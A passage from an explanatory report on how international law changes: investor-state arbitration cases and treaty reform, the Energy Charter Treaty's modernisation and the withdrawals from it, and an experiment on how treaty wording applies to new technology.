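| Treaty on state conduct | 27 Apr 2007 | None | None | Not yet | Not yet |
| Budapest Convention | No single event | Feb 1997 | 8 Nov 2001 | 1 Jul 2004 | Jan 2007 in the US |
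| UN Convention against Cybercrime | No single event | 27 Dec 2019 | 8 Aug 2024 (adopted 24 Dec 2024) | Not yet | Not yet |

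## Investment treaty reform after environmental disputes

States have signed more than 3,300 agreements that protect foreign investors. Most are bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly. The treaties attracted little public attention until companies began using them to claim compensation for environmental and health measures. The three members of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) reinterpreted their rules within a year of the first award against one of them, but most other governments have kept their old treaties.

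### How a company sues a state

Investor-state arbitration lets a foreign investor sue a state before a tribunal under a treaty. The state consents to this when it joins the treaty, so the investor does not need its own government's support.

1. The company notifies the government of the dispute. Many treaties then require a waiting period, often six months, for talks.
2. It files a claim under a set of arbitration rules, usually those of the World Bank's arbitration centre or of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL).
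3. Each side normally appoints one arbitrator. The two sides agree on a third, or an outside authority picks one.
4. The tribunal decides whether the treaty covers the investor, whether the state broke a promise in it, and how much the state owes.
5. The loser cannot appeal on the merits, though a court or a special committee can annul an award on narrow grounds. Courts in most countries will enforce it.

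An investment tribunal cannot strike down a law, but it can order the state to compensate an investor if the law breaches a treaty. Most of the difficulty comes from two treaty obligations. States must compensate investors whose property they expropriate, and most treaties extend this to indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps the property but loses most of its value. States must also give investors "fair and equitable treatment", which older treaties do not define.

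If a government bans a solvent because it causes cancer, a foreign company that built a factory to make the solvent still owns the factory, but the factory may be almost worthless. Under an old treaty, the company can argue that the ban expropriated its investment, or that the ban was unfair because officials had encouraged the company to build. The ban may be good policy, and the tribunal may well reject the claim, but many old treaties have no health or environmental exception that would settle the matter.

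Investors had brought 1,463 known cases against states by the end of 2025, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Tribunals decided 38 per cent of concluded cases for the state and awarded the investor money in 29 per cent. The parties settled another 17 per cent, mostly on secret terms.

Critics also worry that the risk of investor claims deters governments from passing laws. The campaign report *ISDS vs. the Climate* (Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe, 2026) argues that investors can often get what they want by threatening a claim. The effect is hard to measure, because a government that quietly drops a proposal leaves little evidence of its reasons.

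### Metalclad, Methanex and Philip Morris

In 1993 the American company Metalclad bought a site in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí for a hazardous waste landfill. Federal officials had approved the project and, according to the tribunal, led the company to believe that it needed no local permit. Residents opposed the landfill, and the town refused a building permit in December 1995, after Metalclad had finished construction. In 1997 the state governor made the land a reserve for rare cacti. On 30 August 2000 the tribunal ordered Mexico to pay $16.7 million. It found that Mexico had treated Metalclad unfairly, because its permit rules were not transparent, and had expropriated the investment. The arbitrators considered it unnecessary to ask why the governor had created the reserve.

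Methanex, a Canadian company, made methanol, an ingredient of the petrol additive MTBE. California ordered a phase-out of MTBE in March 1999 because it was contaminating groundwater, and Methanex claimed about $970 million from the United States. The tribunal rejected the claim in August 2005 and ordered Methanex to pay the costs. It held that a non-discriminatory regulation, adopted for a public purpose and with due process, is not normally an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. That reasoning is much more favourable to governments than the Metalclad award, but arbitration tribunals do not have to follow one another's decisions.

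Australia announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011 Philip Morris moved its Australian business under the ownership of its Hong Kong company, and that November it sued under the 1993 treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. In December 2015 the tribunal dismissed the case as an abuse of rights, because the company had restructured when it could already foresee the dispute. The tribunal never decided whether plain packaging broke the treaty. New Zealand held back its own plain packaging law while it waited for the outcome of the challenges to Australia's, which is probably the clearest example of the delay that critics describe.

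### The NAFTA interpretation

On 31 July 2001, eleven months after the Metalclad award, the trade ministers of Canada, Mexico and the United States issued a binding interpretation of NAFTA. They declared that "fair and equitable treatment" required no more than the minimum standard customary international law gave foreigners, and that breaking another part of NAFTA did not in itself breach this requirement. The second point addressed the Metalclad tribunal's reasoning, which had taken a duty of transparency from elsewhere in the agreement. A Canadian court had set aside that part of the award in May 2001 but left most of the compensation in place.

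Metalclad was one of several reasons for the interpretation. In November 2000 a tribunal had ruled against Canada over a ban on exporting toxic waste, and in April 2001 another, in a case about timber exports, had read "fair and equitable treatment" as requiring more than customary law. The interpretation came less than four months after the April ruling. The United States was defending itself against a claim by Methanex at the time, so all three governments had a stake in narrowing the standard.

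The three NAFTA governments could also act without a new treaty. The agreement let a commission of their ministers issue interpretations that bound tribunals and needed no ratification. The timber tribunal complained that the commission's interpretation looked more like an amendment, and found Canada liable anyway, but other tribunals began to apply it in 2002.

The interpretation did not change the rule on expropriation, even though the Metalclad tribunal had read that rule very broadly. The United States narrowed it only in later treaties with other countries, starting with Singapore and Chile in 2003. NAFTA's text stayed in force until 1 July 2020, almost twenty years after the award. The replacement agreement ended investor-state arbitration between the United States and Canada, apart from a three-year period for claims about older investments, and kept a narrower version between the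 United States and Mexico. President Trump had demanded the renegotiation mainly because of trade, so little of the change can be attributed to Metalclad.

### Rewriting or ending treaties one at a time

Most investment treaties have no equivalent of the NAFTA commission. A government that wants different terms usually writes a model treaty as its opening text for negotiations, then has to persuade each partner to accept it. Otherwise it can end the treaty.

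India lost an investment treaty case to the Australian company White Industries on 30 November 2011. White had won a commercial arbitration against India's state coal company, and the Indian courts had spent more than nine years without settling whether to enforce that award. The treaty tribunal awarded White about A$4 million plus interest. India responded by approving a new model treaty in December 2015, four years after the tribunal's decision. The model drops the promise of fair and equitable treatment and requires investors to seek a remedy in India for five years before they can start arbitration. In 2016 India told 57 countries that it was ending their treaties and invited them to negotiate new ones.

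The White case did not concern the environment, and the sum was tiny for a country of India's size. Investors almost immediately threatened larger claims over telecoms licences that the Supreme Court cancelled in February 2012 and over a retroactive tax law that affected Vodafone. The award alerted Indian officials to the treaties, but the later disputes probably did more to make them act.

Australia took longer to replace the treaty that Philip Morris had used against it. Its new investment agreement with Hong Kong, which bars claims over tobacco control, entered into force in January 2020, 8.2 years after the company filed its case. South Africa gave notice to end its treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg in September 2012, almost six years after European mining investors challenged its black economic empowerment rules, although it had not lost that case.

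### What researchers found about states that are sued

These examples are all governments that changed course, so they don't show how often a claim leads to change. *When the claim hits* (Poulsen and Aisbett, 2013) used statistics on treaty signing and interviews with officials to study how developing countries handled investment treaties. It found that governments often ignored the risk until an investor sued them. The paper's explanation, drawn from psychology, is that people tend to disregard unlikely but costly events when they cannot recall a vivid example, and a claim against another country was apparently not vivid enough.

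In 2018, Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson estimated how the chance that two governments would renegotiate their bilateral investment treaty changed with the number of new claims against them, under any treaty, in the previous year. They followed 2,043 treaties that were in force by 2007, tracking each one year by year until the parties renegotiated it or the data ended in 2010. They found 177 renegotiations, and the chance of renegotiation in any given year was only about 0.6 per cent.

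Claims made renegotiation more likely. The model predicts that the parties will renegotiate about 15 per cent of treaties within thirty years if neither government has recently been sued, and about 25 per cent if they have faced at least three claims in the previous three years. The effect held for claims from the year before, from three years before and over all three years. A claim can therefore bring change within a few years, but the median wait is longer than thirty years even for governments that investors sue often.

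To isolate the effect of claims on renegotiation, Haftel and Thompson counted only claims from earlier years, which a renegotiation could not have caused. They also controlled for the treaty's age, entry into the European Union, shifts between left-wing and right-wing governments, democratisation, changes in relative wealth and earlier renegotiations. Joining the EU mattered about as much as being sued. The worldwide number of new claims did not make renegotiation more likely, which counts against the idea that a general change of mood caused both the claims and the renegotiations.

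This evidence is weaker than experimental evidence. A government that turns against foreign companies may cancel their contracts, get sued and then renegotiate its treaties. In that case, the change in policy would have led to both the claim and the renegotiation. Controlling for the party in power removes only part of this problem. The data also stop before India ended its treaties.

The 2018 analysis also counted renegotiations whether they favoured investors or states, and some governments, including Germany and China, had renegotiated to give investors stronger rights to arbitration. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (Thompson, Broude and Haftel, 2019) instead scored how much freedom to regulate each treaty leaves the state. It found that exposure to claims leads governments either to renegotiate for more freedom or to terminate, though the effect varied with the kind of involvement in a case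 and with the provision. *Last Year's Model?* compared many countries' model treaties with the agreements they signed, and found signs of learning in the rules on how states must treat investors but none in the provisions on arbitration. Bargaining power may help explain why some governments that want reform do not get it, as Huikuri argues, since the other party has to agree to new terms.

### Reform at the UN trade law commission

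Wealthy countries became more interested in general reform once companies sued them too. Philip Morris sued Australia, for example, and the Swedish energy company Vattenfall sued Germany. In July 2017, almost 17 years after the Metalclad award, UNCITRAL told one of its working groups to consider reform of investor-state arbitration. The group spent its first four sessions identifying problems and deciding that reform was desirable. By March 2026 it had met 21 times, usually for a week, whereas the mercury negotiators needed five sessions to agree on a treaty.

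| Reform | Status |
|---|---|
| Code of conduct for arbitrators and texts on mediation | Adopted July 2023 |
| Toolkit for preventing disputes | Adopted July 2025 |
| Advisory centre to help poorer states defend themselves | Agreed in principle July 2024; final text July 2026 |
| Eleven extra rules for arbitration proceedings | Adopted July 2026 |
| Other procedural provisions, for use in treaties | Under negotiation |
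| Permanent tribunal and separate appeal tribunal | Under negotiation |
| Treaty to bring the reforms together | Planned |

The easier items came first, including extra rules on matters such as evidence, costs and outside funding of claims, which a tribunal can use without a new treaty. Even the advisory centre has no agreed location. Thailand and Morocco both want to host it, so delegates left the location out of the statute and sent the text to the General Assembly, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by observers from a Russian legal research centre.

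The proposed tribunals would change the system most, because permanent judges and an appeal could produce consistent rulings. Governments have not agreed that the tribunals should exist, and UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) records delegates' reminder that discussing the design did not imply such agreement. Delegates also disagreed about who would pay and which disputes the tribunals could hear. The first day of the working group's March 2026 session had no interpreters because the UN was short of cash. In August, Singapore nevertheless announced a bid to host the main tribunal (Lum, 2026, *Singapore will bid to host international tribunal for investor-state disputes*).

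UNCITRAL Working Group III plans to finish its reform of investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS) in 2027, according to ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform*, and the UN General Assembly has given it an extra week of meetings in 2026 and another in 2027. The 2027 date looks optimistic. IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow* reports that in early 2026 delegates agreed to give states broad scope for counterclaims, which could let a government seek damages from a polluting investor, but postponed deciding how tribunals calculate compensation.

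The working group also has a mandate to reform procedure, but disputes over health and environmental laws arise mainly from the promises in the treaties. *ISDS Reform Without Remedy* (Mehranvar, 2025) reports that some delegations tried to add a provision on the right to regulate, which was still in dispute in April 2025. A permanent tribunal could therefore apply the same vague clauses that the Metalclad arbitrators applied.

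### Thousands of old treaties

According to UNCTAD, 2,661 investment agreements were in force at the end of 2025, and states had signed 85 per cent of them in 2010 or earlier. During 2025 governments signed 44 new agreements and ended nine. New agreements usually take effect alongside the old ones, and investors choose whichever suits them. More than 90 per cent of the new cases in 2025 relied on agreements from before 2010.

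Countries ended treaties faster in the decade before 2025. UNCTAD's *The reform of international investment agreements* (2025) counts 379 terminations between 2015 and 2024, only 41 of which came with a replacement. At that rate, ending the remaining old treaties would take another sixty years, and at the 2025 rate about 250. Both figures are crude, since parties can also amend a treaty without ending it, but even sixty years is longer than investor-state arbitration under treaties has existed, since it began in 1987.

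Much of the faster pace that decade came from a single court case. In March 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between Slovakia and the Dutch health insurer Achmea, that an arbitration clause in a treaty between two member states was incompatible with EU law. In May 2020, 23 member states signed an agreement that ended about 130 treaties among them and cancelled the sunset clauses, which would have kept protecting existing investments for years. EU members could act together because they shared a court whose rulings bound them all, and no such court exists for the rest of the world.

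UNCITRAL's planned treaty is meant to let a state update many old agreements with one ratification. States have tried this on a narrower subject with the UN's Mauritius Convention of 2014, which applies newer rules on open hearings and published documents to older investment treaties. It applies only where governments choose to join, and few have.

Even new treaty wording may not change outcomes much. Schultz and Dupont's *Dynamics of change in international investment law* cites studies by Wolfgang Alschner and Federico Ortino, who both concluded that outcomes had hardly changed in 25 years despite better texts. This must be partly because most cases still rest on old treaties. Alschner also found that tribunals tend to interpret new treaties in light of old ones, so the date a reformed investment treaty enters into force is a poor guide to when practice changes.

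### Dates for the investment cases

The UNCITRAL timeline starts with Metalclad, although no single case prompted UNCITRAL's work. India's model treaty is not binding, so its implementation date is that of India's treaty with Belarus, which is based on the model.

| Instrument | Shock | Mandate | Agreed text | Entry into force | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAFTA interpretation | 30 Aug 2000 | None needed | 31 Jul 2001 | 31 Jul 2001 | 2002 (first tribunals) |
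| Replacement of NAFTA's investment chapter | 30 Aug 2000 | May 2017 | 30 Sep 2018 | 1 Jul 2020 | Jul 2023 (end of claims under old rules between the US and Canada) |
| India's model treaty | 30 Nov 2011 | 2012 (review) | Dec 2015 | Non-binding | Mar 2020 (Belarus) |
| Australia–Hong Kong agreement | 21 Nov 2011 | May 2017 | 26 Mar 2019 | 17 Jan 2020 | 17 Jan 2020 |
| EU termination agreement | 6 Mar 2018 | Jan 2019 | 5 May 2020 | 29 Aug 2020 | 2020–22 |
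| UNCITRAL procedural texts | 30 Aug 2000 | Jul 2017 | Jul 2023 (first); Jul 2026 (extra arbitration rules) | Non-binding | Incomplete |
| UNCITRAL permanent tribunals | 30 Aug 2000 | Jul 2017 | None | Not yet | Not yet |

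## The Energy Charter Treaty: reform and withdrawal

Most investment treaties have two parties, and either can end the treaty by giving notice to the other. The Energy Charter Treaty has dozens of members, which can amend it only by unanimous vote. After companies began bringing claims under it against Western European governments, its members spent six years agreeing on a new text. Many governments left before the work was finished, but they must still protect existing investments for twenty years after leaving.

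### What the treaty protects

States signed the treaty in Lisbon on 17 December 1994, and it entered into force on 16 April 1998. Western Europe wanted oil and gas from the former Soviet Union, but its companies were reluctant to pay for wells and pipelines that a new government might seize. The treaty covers energy trade, transit and investment, but nearly all the controversy concerns the investment chapter. In it, governments make the same promises on expropriation and fair treatment as in most bilateral investment treaties, and also promise to keep specific commitments they have made to an investor. Investors can enforce all these promises through arbitration.

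The treaty's original text protects a coal mine in the same way as a wind farm. This mattered little until governments began closing coal plants and refusing drilling permits to limit climate change, which reduced the value of investments they had promised to protect.

Romano's *Vattenfall v. Germany* (2009) counted twenty earlier claims under the treaty, all against Turkey or countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. By December 2023 there were 162 claims, about 70 per cent of them brought by an investor from one EU country against the government of another, according to Aceris Law's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026).

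### Vattenfall's claims against Germany

Vattenfall, a power company owned by the Swedish state, was building a coal plant at Moorburg in Hamburg when the Green Party joined the city's government in 2008. That September the city issued a permit with strict limits on the plant's use of river water. Vattenfall argued that the limits made the plant uneconomic, and on 30 March 2009 it requested arbitration. It sought about €1.4 billion, according to IISD's *Background paper on Vattenfall v. Germany arbitration*.

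The two sides settled in August 2010. The settlement, which ICSID's *Award* (2011) reproduces, required Hamburg to issue a modified water permit and release Vattenfall from promises to build heating pipelines and a cooler. It did not require Germany to pay compensation. The plant opened in 2015 and closed in 2021 under Germany's programme for retiring coal plants.

In May 2012 Vattenfall filed another claim. After the Fukushima accident, Germany had decided to close all its nuclear plants by 2022, and Vattenfall owned shares in two of them. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* lists a claim of €4.7 billion and a settlement of €1.425 billion, which the government announced in March 2021. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argues that this was far too much, because Vattenfall could hardly have expected more if it had won. Germany was under pressure from its Constitutional Court as well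 as from the treaty. The court had ruled in 2016 that the nuclear companies deserved some compensation, and in 2020 that the government had still not provided it properly.

Romano asked in 2009 whether the Moorburg claim was an anomaly or the start of a trend, and thought it too early to tell. The claim is therefore a fair point from which to measure how long the law took to adapt, since an observer at the time could see that the treaty might conflict with environmental policy in rich countries.

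### Solar power in Spain and coal in the Netherlands

The largest group of claims came from investors in clean energy. In 2007 Spain promised generous prices for solar power, and investors built far more than the government had planned for. After the financial crisis Spain cut the payments in several steps, and by 2014 it had replaced the system. Investors filed about fifty claims. The first tribunal to rule, in January 2016, found for Spain, but in May 2017 another awarded the investor Eiser €128 million, and many more awards against Spain followed. A committee later annulled Eiser's award because an arbitrator had not disclosed his links to one of the investor's experts.

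The Netherlands passed a law in December 2019 that bans burning coal for electricity from 2030. Two German companies, RWE and Uniper, had opened coal plants there a few years earlier, and both filed claims under the treaty in 2021. RWE sought €1.4 billion. Neither case reached a decision. The German government made Uniper drop its claim as a condition of rescuing the company in the 2022 gas crisis. RWE gave up after Germany's highest civil court ruled in July 2023 that arbitration between EU parties was inadmissible. A Dutch court had meanwhile found that the government owed the companies nothing under ordinary law.

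A Swiss case could settle the question the Dutch cases left open. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (AET), a utility owned by the canton of Ticino, owns about 16 per cent of a German coal plant at Lünen that opened in 2013 and must close in 2031. Germany compensated the owners of plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, but not the owners of Lünen. In its memorial, AET argues that a state must compensate an investor it forces to sacrifice a lawful investment for the public good, though it does not dispute Germany's right to ban coal (Azienda Elettrica Ticinese, 2024). AET brought the claim alone because it is the only owner from outside the EU. The other 28 are municipal utilities from EU countries.

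### Six years of reform

The Energy Charter Conference, in which all the parties meet, approved a list of topics for reform in November 2018. The EU pushed most strongly for reform. On 24 June 2022 the negotiators reached an agreement in principle, but several EU governments thought it did too little for the climate. That autumn France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, among others, announced that they would leave. Those four countries abstained in November when EU members voted on whether to support the reform, so the EU had no majority in favor. The EU then asked the conference to postpone its own vote.

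The deadlock lasted two years. Some EU members wanted everyone to leave and others wanted to stay in a reformed treaty. Tropper (2024), in *The Completion of the Modernisation of the ECT and the Provisional Application*, describes the compromise that Belgium brokered in 2024. The EU would leave, and in return the members that remained could vote for the reform without the others blocking it. The conference adopted the new text on 3 December 2024.

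The reform makes the treaty's promises much narrower:

- It replaces the vague duty of fair and equitable treatment with a closed list of breaches.
- It states that genuine climate measures are generally not indirect expropriation.
- It excludes arbitration between an EU investor and an EU government.
- It ends protection for new fossil fuel investments in the EU from 3 September 2025, with a few exceptions. Older ones lose it ten years after that part of the reform enters into force, and by the end of 2040 at the latest.

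Countries outside the EU could choose whether to exclude fossil fuels, and most did not.

The amendments enter into force once three-quarters of the parties have ratified them, and then only among those that have done so. A trade amendment adopted in 1998 took about eleven years to complete this procedure. To avoid a similar wait, the parties agreed to apply the reform provisionally from 3 September 2025 unless they opted out beforehand. A state can be held liable under a treaty it applies only provisionally. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos under the original treaty, which Russia had applied provisionally until 2009 but never ratified.

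Aceris Law lists thirty states that should have begun applying the reform. Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, Switzerland and Japan are among those that declined to do so. The Energy Charter Secretariat's *All News* reports only two ratifications up to October 2026, by Slovakia in March and Croatia in September. The treaty still has more than thirty parties, so the reform needs more than twenty ratifications, though each withdrawal lowers that number slightly.

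### The departures

Leaving the treaty requires one written notice, which takes effect a year later. Italy was the first to leave, mainly to save its membership fees. The dates below come mostly from the Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty* and the Secretariat.

| Party | Notice | Withdrawal takes effect | Existing investments protected until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 31 Dec 2014 | 1 Jan 2016 | Jan 2036 |
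| France | 7 Dec 2022 | 8 Dec 2023 | Dec 2043 |
| Germany | 19 Dec 2022 | 20 Dec 2023 | Dec 2043 |
| Poland | 28 Dec 2022 | 29 Dec 2023 | Dec 2043 |
| Luxembourg | 16 Jun 2023 | 17 Jun 2024 | Jun 2044 |
| Slovenia | 13 Oct 2023 | 14 Oct 2024 | Oct 2044 |
| Portugal | 1 Feb 2024 | 2 Feb 2025 | Feb 2045 |
| Spain | 16 Apr 2024 | 17 Apr 2025 | Apr 2045 |
| United Kingdom | 26 Apr 2024 | 27 Apr 2025 | Apr 2045 |
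| Netherlands | 27 Jun 2024 | 28 Jun 2025 | Jun 2045 |
| EU and Euratom | 27 Jun 2024 | 28 Jun 2025 | Jun 2045 |
| Denmark | 3 Sep 2024 | 4 Sep 2025 | Sep 2045 |
| Lithuania | 7 Aug 2025 | 8 Aug 2026 | Aug 2046 |
| Iceland | 16 Mar 2026 | 17 Mar 2027 | Mar 2047 |
| Ireland | 27 Apr 2026 | 28 Apr 2027 | Apr 2047 |
| Romania | 22 May 2026 | 23 May 2027 | May 2047 |
| Bulgaria | 25 Aug 2026 | 26 Aug 2027 | Aug 2047 |
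| Moldova | 29 Sep 2026 | 30 Sep 2027 | Sep 2047 |
| Sweden | 6 Oct 2026 | 7 Oct 2027 | Oct 2047 |

All six governments that gave notice of withdrawal in 2026 were on Aceris Law's list of states due to apply the reform, so they abandoned it within about a year of its start. Iceland and Romania cited climate policy. The four EU members among the six were also under legal pressure. Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on 16 Member States to withdraw* (2026) reports that on 30 January 2026 the Commission sent formal notices, the first step towards a court case, to the sixteen EU countries still in the treaty. Twelve of the sixteen have not given notice of withdrawal: Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Malta and Slovakia. Slovakia and Croatia ratified the reform after receiving the Commission's letters.

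### Twenty more years

Under the treaty's sunset clause, Article 47(3), every investment that exists on the day a withdrawal takes effect remains protected for another twenty years. The reform left the clause unchanged.

If a Japanese company bought a share in a Dutch gas terminal in 2020, the treaty protects its investment until 28 June 2045, 20 years after the Dutch withdrawal took effect. The company could still bring a claim if the Dutch government closed the terminal in 2044. The same is true if it bought the share in May 2025, eleven months after the Netherlands gave notice, but a share bought in July 2025 has no protection under the treaty.

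Italy has already faced a claim of this kind. The British company Rockhopper bought the rights to Ombrina Mare, an oil field off Italy's Adriatic coast, for about €36 million in 2014, while an application to start production was pending. In December 2015 the Italian parliament restored a ban on drilling within twelve miles of the coast. Italy's withdrawal from the treaty took effect on 1 January 2016, and four weeks later the government rejected the application. The sunset clause allowed Rockhopper to sue in 2017.

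On 23 August 2022 a tribunal awarded Rockhopper €190 million plus interest, about five times what the company had paid. The award came two months after the agreement in principle on reform, and campaigners used it as an argument for leaving. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Rockhopper v. Italy*, a committee annulled the award on 2 June 2025 because one arbitrator had not disclosed an old criminal conviction, which a court had later quashed. The committee therefore left open whether Italy owed compensation for its ban.

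Rockhopper had insured itself against annulment of the award and was due €31 million from the policy, according to IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026). It has started the case again, and a new tribunal was in place by April 2026. If Rockhopper wins, Italy may have to pay under a treaty it has left for a decision it made more than a decade earlier.

### Komstroy and the attempt to cancel the clause

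On 2 September 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Komstroy* that the treaty's arbitration clause does not cover claims by an EU investor against an EU member state. The dispute itself was between Moldova and a Ukrainian company's successor, neither of them from the EU. The court followed its reasoning in *Achmea*, its 2018 ruling on treaties between two member states. Arbitrators in such cases may have to interpret EU law, but they cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice, which has the final say on it.

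EU members then tried to write this into international law. In June 2024, 26 of them and the EU, but not Hungary, issued a declaration and initialled an agreement with the same content. They signed it on 18 February 2026, and it entered into force on 25 June, after Sweden and Germany had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). France and Bulgaria have since joined them.

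The text is in *Decision (EU) 2025/1904 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The parties declare that the treaty's arbitration clause never applied between EU members, and that the sunset clause therefore has no effect between them either. They present this as what the treaty always meant, not as a change to it, so that it covers old investments and pending cases, which a new rule normally would not. The agreement does not cover investors from outside the EU, such as AET. For those, IISD has published a model agreement that would delete the sunset clause between the EU and other departing countries, such as the UK, but governments have not adopted it.

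Arbitrators have mostly rejected the EU's position ("overwhelmingly", according to a law firm's note, Cuatrecasas' *The EU reinforces its position against intra-EU arbitration under the ECT* (2026)). Their main reason is that their authority comes from the Energy Charter Treaty, which also binds countries such as Japan and Turkey, while the Court of Justice has the last word only on EU law. The original treaty contains no exception for disputes within the EU, and its Article 16 provides that where two agreements conflict, the one more favourable to the investor prevails. An agreement among 26 states also leaves out other parties to the treaty, and arbitrators usually judge whether a state consented to arbitration as of the date of the claim.

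The legal seat of an arbitration can change the result. In June 2022 a tribunal seated in Stockholm dismissed a Danish claim against Spain, partly because EU law applied at its seat. Most claims go to the World Bank's arbitration centre, whose cases have no national seat. In an award the centre published in July 2026, a majority agreed to hear a claim by Irish and German wind investors against Germany, but the tribunal unanimously rejected it on the merits, according to Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026).

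Courts outside the EU have sided with the arbitrators too. On 9 January 2026 a Singapore court upheld an award of £183 million against Poland over a coal project. *Singapore Court Upholds Intra-EU ECT Arbitration Award, Dismisses Objections Based On Komstroy* (Raneda, 2026) reports that the court held that EU law takes priority only within the EU's legal system. Switzerland's highest court had rejected a similar objection from Spain in 2024. Inside the EU, courts will not enforce such awards, and the Commission treats paying them as illegal state aid. Investors who win therefore look for government property to seize in other countries, and some have waited years for their money.

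The new agreement will probably deter some claims, because investors now have less chance of collecting an award, but it is unlikely to end them. In September 2024, three months after the declaration, ExxonMobil's Belgian subsidiary sued the Netherlands over the closure of the Groningen gas field.

### Whether to stay or leave

Schaugg, of IISD, makes the main argument for leaving in *Why the Energy Charter Treaty Modernization Doesn't Deliver for Climate*. Ratification will take years, and until then the old text still binds members that have not applied the reform provisionally. Countries outside the EU that did not exclude fossil fuels still protect them. EU members would also remain in a treaty that investors keep using in breach of EU law. Schaugg wants departing governments to leave together and cancel the sunset clause among themselves.

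The argument for staying also rests on the sunset clause, which binds a country that has left to the old, broad promises for twenty years. A member that applies the reform has narrower obligations straight away. Old fossil fuel investments in the Netherlands, which has left, are protected until 2045, whereas protection in an EU member that stays should end by 2040. Countries that leave also give up the reformed treaty's continued protection for new wind and solar projects and for European companies that invest in Central Asia or Turkey.

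Staying gains an EU member less than the dates suggest. The reform's narrower protections apply only between countries that have accepted it. Switzerland and Japan have not, so Germany would probably face AET's claim on the old terms even if it had stayed. Leaving makes no difference to new fossil fuel projects in the EU, most of which lost protection in September 2025 anyway. Staying therefore makes the most sense for a government that mainly wants to attract or protect investment in renewable energy and expects its partners to ratify the reform. Most EU governments have decided to leave, and the Commission's legal action gives the rest little choice.

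### Dates for the Energy Charter Treaty

The reform took 15.7 years from Vattenfall's first claim to an adopted text, and the parties had no negotiating mandate for the first 9.7. Withdrawal took almost as long. Germany, the target of that claim, gave notice after 13.7 years and the EU after 15.2. For withdrawal, the table uses the date of notice in place of an agreed text, and implementation is complete when the last investments made before withdrawal lose protection. For the interpretation agreement, the starting point is a later shock, the *Komstroy* ruling.

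| Instrument | Shock | Mandate | Agreed text | Entry into force | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed treaty | 30 Mar 2009 | Nov 2018 | 3 Dec 2024 (in principle 24 Jun 2022) | Not yet; provisional from 3 Sep 2025 | Incomplete |
| Germany's withdrawal | 30 Mar 2009 | None needed | 19 Dec 2022 | 20 Dec 2023 | Dec 2043 |
| EU's withdrawal | 30 Mar 2009 | None needed | 27 Jun 2024 | 28 Jun 2025 | Jun 2045 |
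| EU interpretation agreement | 2 Sep 2021 | Oct 2022 (Commission draft) | 26 Jun 2024 | 25 Jun 2026 | Contested by tribunals |

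## Applying old rules to new technology without a new treaty

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to make financing terrorism a crime. No government had to sign or ratify anything. The members of the Energy Charter Treaty, by comparison, took six years to agree on a new text that is still not fully in force. States can change the law without a new treaty in several ways. The quickest is a binding Security Council resolution, but any permanent member can veto one.

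### How law changes while the text stays the same

The parties to a treaty can agree on what it means. Under the UN Charter, most Security Council decisions need the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members, which seems to let any of them block a decision by abstaining. Since 1946, however, the Council has not treated an abstention as a veto, although that phrase has never changed. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted this practice in 1971. The three NAFTA governments used a more formal version of this method in 2001. According to Krisch, the International Law Commission gives less weight to a practice that only some of the parties share, and it avoided suggesting that practice can modify a treaty as well as clarify it.

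Courts can also extend the meaning of old treaty terms. An 1858 treaty let Costa Rica use Nicaragua's San Juan river for commerce, and Nicaragua argued that in 1858 "commerce" meant only trade in goods. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the word also covered carrying tourists. It reasoned that the parties had used a generic term in a treaty with no end date, so they must have expected its meaning to develop. Krisch and Yildiz, in *From Drivers to Bystanders*, argue that governments often play only a secondary part in such changes. In trade law, for example, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges were central until recently.

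Customary international law can change as states change what they do and what they accept as law. The Security Council can also impose new duties, because UN members promise in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions.

With a new technology, the usual question is whether an old rule already covers it, as governments are still arguing about cyberattacks.

### General words and vague words

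Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that how an old rule applies to new technology depends heavily on its wording. Political scientists have usually assumed that precise rules constrain states best and that imprecise ones invite evasion. Canfil divides imprecise terms into general ones, which cover a broad category (such as "vehicle"), and vague ones, which have unclear boundaries (such as "high" or "low").

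If a park had banned horse-drawn carriages in 1885, the ban would not have covered the first cars, which appeared a year later. A ban on "vehicles" would have covered them, and few people would have disputed it. If the ban had been on "unsuitable" vehicles, drivers and park keepers could each have interpreted it in their own favor.

Under a principle from the *Lotus* case of 1927, international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. A new invention missing from a precise list of prohibitions is therefore allowed by default. General wording makes it harder to argue that the invention is allowed, while vague wording lets each government choose whichever reading suits it. Canfil predicts that precise rules will hold for familiar technology but fail for new technology, and that general rules will hold fairly well for both, even when the interpreter's own government would gain from a loophole.

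### The trial

Canfil tested this on 450 people with legal training, whom he recruited through national security law societies at five American law schools. Most were students or recent graduates, about two-fifths had practised law, and a third were not American. They competed for about $25,000 in prizes for persuasive legal briefs. Canfil asked them to spend half an hour, but the median participant spent more than two hours.

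The scenario was set in 2039, when a fictional Orbital Convention limits each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. One country has invented a new satellite, and the participants had to advise whether it counted towards the limit. Canfil varied three things at random, which made eight versions (2 × 2 × 2):

| What varied | One version | The other version |
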